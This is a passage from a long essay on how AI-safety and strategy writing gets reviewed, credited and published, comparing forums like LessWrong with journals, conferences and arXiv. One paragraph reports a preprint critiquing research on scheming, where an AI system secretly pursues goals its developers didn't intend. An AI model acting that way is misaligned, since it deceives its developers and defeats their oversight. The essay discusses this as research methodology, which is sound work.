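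The two studies that Thorstad cited are more favourable. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health had funded since 1980. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after they allowed for the applicant's record. They could study only funded projects, so the comparison leaves out the applications that the panels rejected. Ferric Fang and colleagues later reanalysed the same data and found that the scores predicted little among the best-rated applications, where most of the hard choices are made.

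David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) followed nearly 30,000 papers submitted to four leading economics journals, including rejected ones. Papers that referees recommended more strongly later got more citations. But when referees rated two papers equally, the one by the more widely published author usually got more citations. Either the referees were harder on established authors, or economists cite well-known people more than their papers deserve.

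Both studies measure attention rather than correctness. A paper with a serious mistake can be cited hundreds of times, sometimes by people pointing out the mistake.

### What carries over to strategic ideas

The finding that committees disagree probably carries over best to strategic writing. Machine learning reviewers have shared benchmarks and fairly settled methods, yet they still disagreed on half of the accepted papers. Reviewers of strategic arguments have neither, and those who reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI gave estimates of the risk that differed by a factor of at least several hundred thousand. An author whose strategic paper is rejected by one journal therefore learns rather little about its quality.

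The trials with planted errors apply only partly to strategic arguments. Some mistakes in these arguments closely resemble those in the medical papers, including Kiely's sum and MacAskill's claim that nobody had thought about AI risk a few decades earlier. A referee might well have caught both. But the worst mistakes are often missing considerations, and researchers can't plant an omission and count who finds it, because people dispute whether the missing consideration matters.

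Citation studies are the least useful evidence of which process catches more errors. A community will often cite and upvote arguments it agrees with, so neither citations nor karma can show whether the community is right.

### One paper that faced both kinds of critic

The author who replied to Thorstad on the EA Forum, whose preprint was cited far more than its refereed version, also compared the referees' criticisms with those made online and thought neither set was better in every way. But the criticism that later proved strongest came from LessWrong and Twitter, where users argued that growth was faster than exponential, partly because of post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. No referee had mentioned this.

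The author didn't name the paper, but it was probably "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks", released in 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then found the length of task that each AI model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The criticism matters a lot for forecasts. Suppose models can now do tasks that take a person an hour. If that length doubles every seven months, it will reach 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work, after 70 months. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it will take about 46 months, two years less. The two curves look much the same over the first few doublings, so a referee who looked only at past data could easily be satisfied.

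This is good evidence that forum readers can see something important that referees miss. Perhaps the referees checked whether the data supported the paper's claims about the past, while forum readers wanted to know when AI would be able to do their jobs. But it is one author's judgement of one paper, on a subject that LessWrong readers follow closely. A paper on insurance or disaster research would have had fewer such readers, and its author might have rated the referees more highly.

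### Whether the critics are independent

Cohen's complaint about his neglected theorem shows how forum criticism can go wrong in both directions. In a paper at a leading conference on AI theory, he had proved that a certain kind of agent will not aim to kill everyone if one of its parameters is high enough, even though it will be at least as intelligent as a person. His post about it on the Alignment Forum got 22 upvotes and one comment. Cohen thought researchers who feared that AI would kill everyone should have been more interested.

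The most popular reply to Cohen's complaint came from a reader who knew his work well and had put another of his papers on a syllabus. The reader thought Cohen's summary left out the hard part. The agent has to update its beliefs in a particular way, its initial beliefs have to include the truth, and people would still have to work out how to build such an agent. The reader thought researchers had ignored the theorem because its assumptions made it much less relevant than it sounded.

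The reader also said that the agent relied on a human mentor with access to "the ground truth of the universe". Cohen answered that the proof assumed nothing about the mentor, who could be a two-year-old or a corpse. The reader added a note that Cohen disputed this, but still said the system was only as safe as its mentor. Cohen replied that the theorem about not aiming to kill everyone held whatever the mentor was like. He was baffled that so many people had upvoted a comment with errors he thought were easy to check.

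The reader's main point seems fair, since Cohen's one-sentence summary made the result sound easier to use than it was, but Cohen seems to be right about the mentor. The same comment gave forum users a useful correction and a mistaken one, and they couldn't vote on the two separately. The conference's referees had presumably checked the proof, but it wasn't their job to say whether anyone could build the agent.

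The critique of Conjecture, the AI safety company, suggests that insiders can be severe. The critics posted it on the EA Forum under a shared pseudonym and judged the company by academic standards, asking for testable theories. But they evidently didn't feel free to sign their names, and Conjecture could decline to answer in detail without losing a publication. A journal would usually reject a paper if its author declined to answer the editor in detail.

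In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, gave a broader warning about research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Their preprint, "Lessons from a Chimp", compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes to use language. The ape researchers had relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human abilities into the animals' behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues feared that scheming researchers were doing the same, often without a proper control condition or a clear theory of what scheming is.

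They also thought the field was too closely knit. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they observe that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers and already expected very powerful AI soon. People who are worried about rogue AI may be quicker to see it in ambiguous behaviour. They criticise the field's methods but take the danger seriously.

In ape language research, the experimenters themselves caught this kind of error. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could produce sentences. But in 1979, after reviewing their video recordings, he and his colleagues reported that Nim was not producing sentences and was largely copying signs that his teachers had just made. A referee reading the earlier papers could have asked for the recordings, but finding the error still required someone to watch them.

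Peer review doesn't guarantee independence either. In a small field, an editor who wants qualified referees will often choose the author's friends or rivals. The "Chimp" paper appeared as a preprint, so it could criticise the field without any journal's permission.

Company researchers face a different kind of review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff examined papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look. Another former OpenAI researcher said that optimistic claims about AI had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. This process may remove embarrassing statements, but it is hardly a way to find errors, and it can keep true results from reaching any critic.

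### Text written by AI

All these methods depend on people having enough time to read. AI has made it very easy to produce text that looks competent, and both forums and conferences have had to change their rules.

LessWrong first set rules for AI-assisted writing in 2025. Authors who used AI had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they couldn't verify, and avoid the usual style of an AI assistant. In practice, the last condition amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones. In 2026 they replaced that condition, and authors must now put AI-written text, including human drafts that an AI substantially rewrote, in marked blocks that name the model. Authors may still use AI for research, light editing and code. Software checks the unmarked text and rejects posts that score too high, even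 from established users.

The LessWrong moderators' reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, it doesn't help for the author to reply that they didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, aren't confident at all. This matters for catching errors because a critic often starts by asking the author what they meant.

Neel Nanda, who studies how AI models work internally, objected that the rule would apply to several of his own popular posts. He dictates a draft, has an AI tidy it in his style, and edits the result. Habryka and another moderator told him those posts were fine, and the detector had scored them all zero. Nanda offered to state that he stood by every word, but Habryka didn't trust authors to judge this correctly, since even high-karma users had made mistakes about it. Another moderator wanted to go further and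 make AI text look like a quotation, so that nobody skimming a post could mistake it for the author's own.

The EA Forum is more lenient. It first asked authors to disclose AI writing themselves, but EA Forum (2026) reports that this failed because careful people disclosed more than they needed to, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming heavy editing. Since July 2026 the forum has automatically labelled posts, from "Partly AI-written" to almost entirely AI-written, and left readers to decide what to read.

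Both sites use Pangram to detect AI-written text. Ruby, who helps run LessWrong, tested it on 1,226 passages that people had written there before 2020, chosen because they seemed likely to fool it, and reported in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty* (2026) that it flagged none of them. This suggests that the false alarm rate on such text is probably below about 0.25%. The test didn't measure how much AI text Pangram misses, and reading so much AI text may have changed how people write since 2020.

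Ruby also ran the detector on samples of 80 posts by new users and 80 by established users from each year. It flagged 74% of new users' posts in 2026, up from 16% in 2024, and 6% of established users' posts, up from 3%. A forum that wants to find unknown people with good ideas now has to search through many machine-written posts.

One EA Forum user argued that moderators were checking the wrong thing, because somebody could accept an AI's faulty research and describe it in their own words without getting an AI label, while a person who had checked every step with an AI's help would get one. Another user replied that karma would deal with bad research, and that the label was there because people have a right to know whom they are talking to. The first user seems right about errors, though the labels do save readers time that they can spend checking arguments.

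Conferences have a similar problem on a larger scale. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers predicted between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new limits. Even with the limits, the public list shows 1,665 submissions. If each paper needs three reports, each of the committee's 99 members is responsible for about 50, although they can pass some to outside reviewers.

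STOC's organisers worried mainly that AI lets people solve open problems without understanding them. Nobody may now appear on more than five papers. Authors must give their names, post the paper publicly before the deadline and record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

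This could mean turning down a correct and important proof. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) raises another concern, that judging people on video may disadvantage non-native English speakers. The talk also doesn't check the proof. Much like LessWrong's rule about testimony, it is meant to ensure that a person stands behind the work and can answer questions about it.

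The two kinds of venue are becoming more alike in some ways. STOC began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2023 but has since stopped, and anyone can read its submissions while they are under review. LessWrong screens more work before publication than it used to. STOC still has expert reviewers who can reject submissions, but it has dropped author anonymity, another feature that Thorstad thought made peer review reliable.

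ICLR, a large machine learning conference, lets established authors submit 20 papers each but newcomers only one, so an unknown researcher with two good ideas has to choose between them. Forums similarly give new users extra scrutiny. Despite ICLR's limits, its submissions have risen from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

The conferences also have different rules on using AI in reviewing. AISTATS, which covers AI and statistics, forbids reviewers to use a language model to write their reports or judge papers for them. STOC lets reviewers use AI to check proofs and look for earlier work if they disclose how they used it and make the final judgement themselves. Public submissions make this easier because reviewers can give a paper to an AI without leaking anything. AI could be especially useful for the tedious checking that human referees often skip, though a proof is much easier to check than an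 argument about humanity's priorities.

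## Who gets credit and who gets heard

ICLR lets established authors submit more papers than newcomers because it treats a publication record as a sign of quality. Universities, forums and preprint servers also use such signs, since nobody has time to judge every stranger's work from scratch.

Credit, credentials and influence are different things. You have credit if people name you as the source of an idea. A credential is a signal that strangers trust, such as a doctorate or a post at Oxford. You have influence if people act on what you say. Dai has credit for updateless decision theory but no academic credentials, and some of the ideas had no influence for a decade or more. A claim can also be influential but misunderstood. In a project linked to FHI, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. Sandberg says the estimate is widely cited and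 misunderstood.

### What a forum reputation is worth

Forum writers get credit almost automatically, because every post has a date and an author's name, even if the name is a pseudonym. In 2020 someone writing as "nostalgebraist" published a technique called the logit lens on LessWrong. A language model processes text through many layers, and normally only the last layer's result is converted into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, so researchers can see how the model's guess develops.

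*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of research on how language models work internally, describes the logit lens as widely used. It cites nostalgebraist as if the pseudonym were a surname, next to ordinary academic papers. So an anonymous author can get proper academic credit for a useful tool, but it would be hard to mention that credit in a job application without giving up anonymity.

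Karma means little to anyone who doesn't use the site. Contests like the one Thornley entered are easier to explain, since a judge has compared the work with other entries. But inside the field, being known seems to matter most. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team called Dovetail, told Transformer that hiring is much easier when he already knows the applicant. One way to become known is to live near San Francisco, where most safety researchers have close friends or partners who work in the field. Another is to write good posts for years, which is the only one of these options open to a good writer on another continent.

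It is hard to say how often posts lead to jobs or grants. Most people who posted famous ideas on forums already had a salary when they did, so their jobs may have led to the posts as often as the reverse.

The field has also started to produce credentials that look much more like a university's. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold over three years. According to Transformer, the programme is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

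### The dispute over Alignment Forum membership

In 2021 a doctoral student in machine learning complained publicly about trying to join the Alignment Forum. The student had begun a review of research on interpreting AI models in August 2020, and a forum member, Owen Shen, later joined the project. The review grew to cover 70 recent papers.

According to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, the student applied twice in 2020, giving more detail about their research and doctorate the second time, and got no answer to either application. In December, Shen contacted a moderator, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong first. A third application also went unanswered. The student learned only in the week before publication that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong and waiting for the moderators to notice them.

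Shen therefore posted the review and dealt with the comments. The student was listed on the site as a co-author but couldn't reply there. Afterwards a moderator declined to make the student a member, then said nobody was really responsible for such decisions.

The student mainly complained that applicants could get an answer only through a personal connection. But the student also worried about how the arrangement would look to other academics, who would have to join a forum about rationality before they could discuss AI safety. The student wrote that candidates for professorships were still avoiding long-term AI safety in their job talks because mentioning it would lose them the offer, except perhaps at Berkeley. If so, a good reputation on LessWrong could have hurt an academic's career.

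An administrator apologised, explaining that the site's chat button would usually have got an answer within a day and that the block on co-authors' replies was a bug. The team used the form to collect information for occasional rounds of invitations, and it was never really an application. The administrator also said that members are more like curators than authors, because they can promote other people's work. Most people with posts on the Alignment Forum aren't members. Before the launch, nearly all the researchers the team consulted said they wouldn't take part in an open online forum. For them, most of the value came from keeping it closed.

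The student found this helpful but thought the site should have explained it, because applicants couldn't tell whether their record was good enough without an acceptance rate or some examples. The student also thought that membership that depended so heavily on trust might look like an "old boys' club". The student had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference, and to discuss it with other researchers there, than to get the review onto the forum.

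The comparison with curators is a good reason to have few members, but it doesn't explain why somebody had to wait months to learn the rules. When another new member asked why they had been approved, an administrator said people usually got in by writing comments that members promoted, attending certain events, or doing alignment work that made the administrator recognise their name. Small academic fields work similarly, but a university normally publishes its entry requirements. The forum had created its own credential, which for a time was harder for outsiders to understand than a degree.

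The student had asked for a way to request promotion and to hear why a request failed. A few months later, in August 2021, the forum introduced almost exactly this. The complaint may have contributed, since the administrator said it had helped the team think about what to improve.

### What Oxford's name did for FHI

University rules limited whom FHI could hire. Sandberg writes that it was practically impossible to employ anyone without a conventional academic background, which usually meant a research post at an elite university. FHI could invite Yudkowsky to speak at its 2008 conference, for example, but would have struggled to hire him. Hiring senior people from disciplines other than philosophy was nearly as difficult. Appointment panels included outside members of the faculty, so some candidates needed a record that those members would understand. The rules sometimes kept FHI from hiring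 people from under-represented groups.

The same university also helped FHI's staff reach policymakers. Sandberg names eight people from FHI whom the UK Parliament invited to present, including Bostrom, Ord, Dafoe and Cohen. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015, and Dafoe addressed a European Parliament subcommittee on security and defence. Several junior researchers took temporary posts in government. In 2021 FHI helped write *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, and a government minister mentioned it favourably in a speech.

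Cohen's theorem about safe AI got one comment on the Alignment Forum, yet Parliament wanted to hear from him. The politicians presumably cared more about his general view of AI than about the theorem, and few of them could have checked the proof. His Oxford affiliation probably mattered more to them than to forum readers, who could judge the work for themselves and weren't impressed.

The effect of Oxford's name is hard to separate from that of FHI's other advantages. The Oxford Martin School, FHI's first funder, encouraged policy work and was willing to support it around the world. The pandemic made officials more interested in global risks. GovAI still works with decision-makers after leaving Oxford, so a team can evidently keep its access after it leaves, though GovAI built much of its reputation there.

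British tabloids evidently thought the Oxford name was worth using, since they attributed stories about hibernating alien robots and human extinction to "Oxford boffins". Few forum writers have had to worry about getting too much coverage, but Sandberg says FHI often did, because the coverage took up time and spread misunderstandings of the research.

### Two books that found other readers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice* reached many people who would never have read a forum. *Superintelligence* went through much private criticism first. FHI gave an early manuscript to people at a conference in January 2011, more than three years before publication, and a study group there discussed later drafts. The book became a bestseller, and funding from new sources followed. In 2015 FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from the first grants of the Future of Life Institute,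 a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The European Research Council later awarded €2 million for work on making decisions under extreme uncertainty.

Ord's *The Precipice* came out in March 2020. Sandberg calls it the first book on existential risk for a wide audience. The UK prime minister quoted it in a speech to the UN General Assembly. Ord also advised the UN Secretary-General's office and contributed to the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*.

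A book suits such readers because it puts the whole argument in one place, whereas a newcomer to a forum has to assemble it from years of posts and replies. But both authors also held positions at Oxford, and Ord's book came out just as a pandemic was showing people that global disasters happen. The same text would almost certainly have influenced governments less on the EA Forum, but it might also have influenced them less as a book by an unknown author in 2017.

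Books can also make it unclear who deserves credit for an idea, because people tend to remember where they read it. Coherent extrapolated volition is an exception, since most people still attribute it to Yudkowsky.

Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent alignment researchers credit Yudkowsky's online writings with helping them decide to join the field. These include his Harry Potter fan fiction, which a grant committee would have been unlikely to fund. Bostrom and Ord persuaded donors and officials that the subject was respectable, but Yudkowsky's influence on people's careers may well have mattered more for AI research, and it didn't require a university post.

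### Citing a forum post

Academics sometimes cite forum writing. Mogensen credited Kiely, and Bostrom credited Yudkowsky in a footnote. But posts and comments often get less detailed references than papers do. Sandberg's report normally gives a paper's author, title and journal. When it quotes a LessWrong comment about FHI's funding, it gives only the web address, so readers have to follow the link to find out who wrote it.

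An author can also change a forum post after somebody has cited it. Posts usually lack a DOI, a permanent identifier that lets people find a paper even if its web address changes. Turning a post into a preprint solves most of these problems, which is one reason to do the tedious rewriting that Krueger's acquaintances wanted to avoid.

Clear cases of an academic taking an idea from a forum without credit are hard to find. Even Meacham, whose procedure resembled Dai's, probably worked independently. A missing citation doesn't show whether the author copied the idea from a forum, forgot where it came from or never saw it there.

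Neglect is probably much more common than theft. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some established researchers had seen poorly supported claims there and concluded that its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but feel very sure. Researchers who believe this are unlikely to search the site for earlier work, and referees who agree won't ask them to, so a forum author can publish an idea first and not get credit for it.

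### Rediscovering published methods

The opposite complaint is better documented: that newcomers from the AI safety community ignore academic work. Saphra and Wiegreffe made this complaint about mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in natural language processing had been publishing studies of how neural networks represent grammar since at least 2016. They held their own workshop in 2018, and a leading conference gave the subject a main track in 2020.

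Mechanistic interpretability began separately, in a series of blog posts about image models that Chris Olah and others at OpenAI published from March 2020. Olah chose the name to distinguish the work from methods that highlight which pixels affected a model's answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the work was new and important in the study of image models. But in 2021 its researchers turned to language models without engaging with the people already studying them. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the newcomers often reinvented old methods and repeated old arguments.

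In probing, for example, a researcher trains a small, simple model to read some fact, such as whether a word is a noun, from the internal state of a larger one. If this works, the larger model seems to contain the information. But critics found that many probes appeared to get more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a successful probe proves little unless the researcher compares it with a suitable baseline. Language researchers had debated these problems thoroughly by about 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, newer probing work has many of the same problems.

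They think many newcomers don't know this history because popular tutorials often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. The student's review of 70 papers could have helped forum readers, but the student couldn't answer their questions about it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe don't claim that the newcomers only repeated old work. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads, the parts of a language model that decide which earlier words to draw on. The newcomers showed how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. They also tested more often whether a pattern they had found caused the model's behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that language researchers were at first mostly unaware of the mechanistic work, so each group neglected the other's work. It also reports the newcomers' defence that their more detailed explanations provided deeper insight.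 That may be true, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the earlier papers.

The dispute involved companies as well as a forum and universities, since much of the early mechanistic work came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that in practice the word "mechanistic" often indicates which community a paper's authors belong to rather than which method they used. By 2024 some of the older researchers were adopting the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the reasons: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The label had come from a community outside the usual academic venues, and academics wanted it even though some of them felt that community had taken too little notice of their work.

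### arXiv's rule on position papers

For people without a university post, arXiv has long been the easiest way to get work in front of academics, but it has become harder to use. On 31 October, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that arXiv's computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Review articles summarise existing research, and position papers are roughly academic opinion pieces.

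According to 404 Media, authors must send proof of the peer review, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it. arXiv was getting hundreds of review articles a month, many of them easy to produce with AI and "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv said it was mostly enforcing an old policy, under which moderators had accepted a few review articles that were interesting and came from people they knew. Ordinary research papers still don't need peer review first. The rule covers only computer science, though other sections may adopt something similar.

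The rule is awkward for strategic writing, because an essay about what people should do about AI is naturally a position paper. Work that is more theoretical might also be at risk. The 2019 preprint on mesa-optimisation was a conceptual argument without experiments, and a moderator today could plausibly reject it as a position paper.

The Alignment Journal doesn't help much with this. It turns away most position essays, and it normally requires a preprint before review, whereas arXiv now requires the review first. Authors can instead post such papers on another server. Stanford Libraries invited the university's authors to use its own repository, which gives papers a DOI immediately, and independent writers can get a DOI from Zenodo, which is open to anyone. The main drawback is that far fewer AI researchers look for new papers in these repositories than on arXiv.

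arXiv has since added more restrictions. Until January 2026, first-time authors needed only an email address from a reputable academic or research institution. They now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported. Independent researchers never had such an address, so the change mainly affects newcomers at universities. It does nothing to help outsiders, who may not know anyone able to endorse them. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher argued that the endorsement system was unfair to some groups. After the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. The letter gives only the researcher's side, but it is easy to see why someone with no academic contacts would find the requirement hard to meet.

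In May arXiv said it would ban people for a year if they submitted careless AI-written work, according to Gault (2026). Since 1 October, it has also limited each person to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that the limits were a stopgap. The site had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these had generated almost 9,000 requests for help from its staff and moderators.

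Avasthi (2026) objected that the free time of volunteer moderators now limits how much science can enter the record each month. Rejected papers count towards the limit too. The complaint is reasonable for people who use AI to do research much faster than before, but someone who writes two or three long essays a year will hardly notice the limit. The endorsement requirement and the rule on position papers matter more to such a writer, because both require the approval of people who already have some standing in the field. LessWrong has neither rule, so an unknown writer with a new argument about AI strategy may have to start there, even if the readers who most need the argument are elsewhere.
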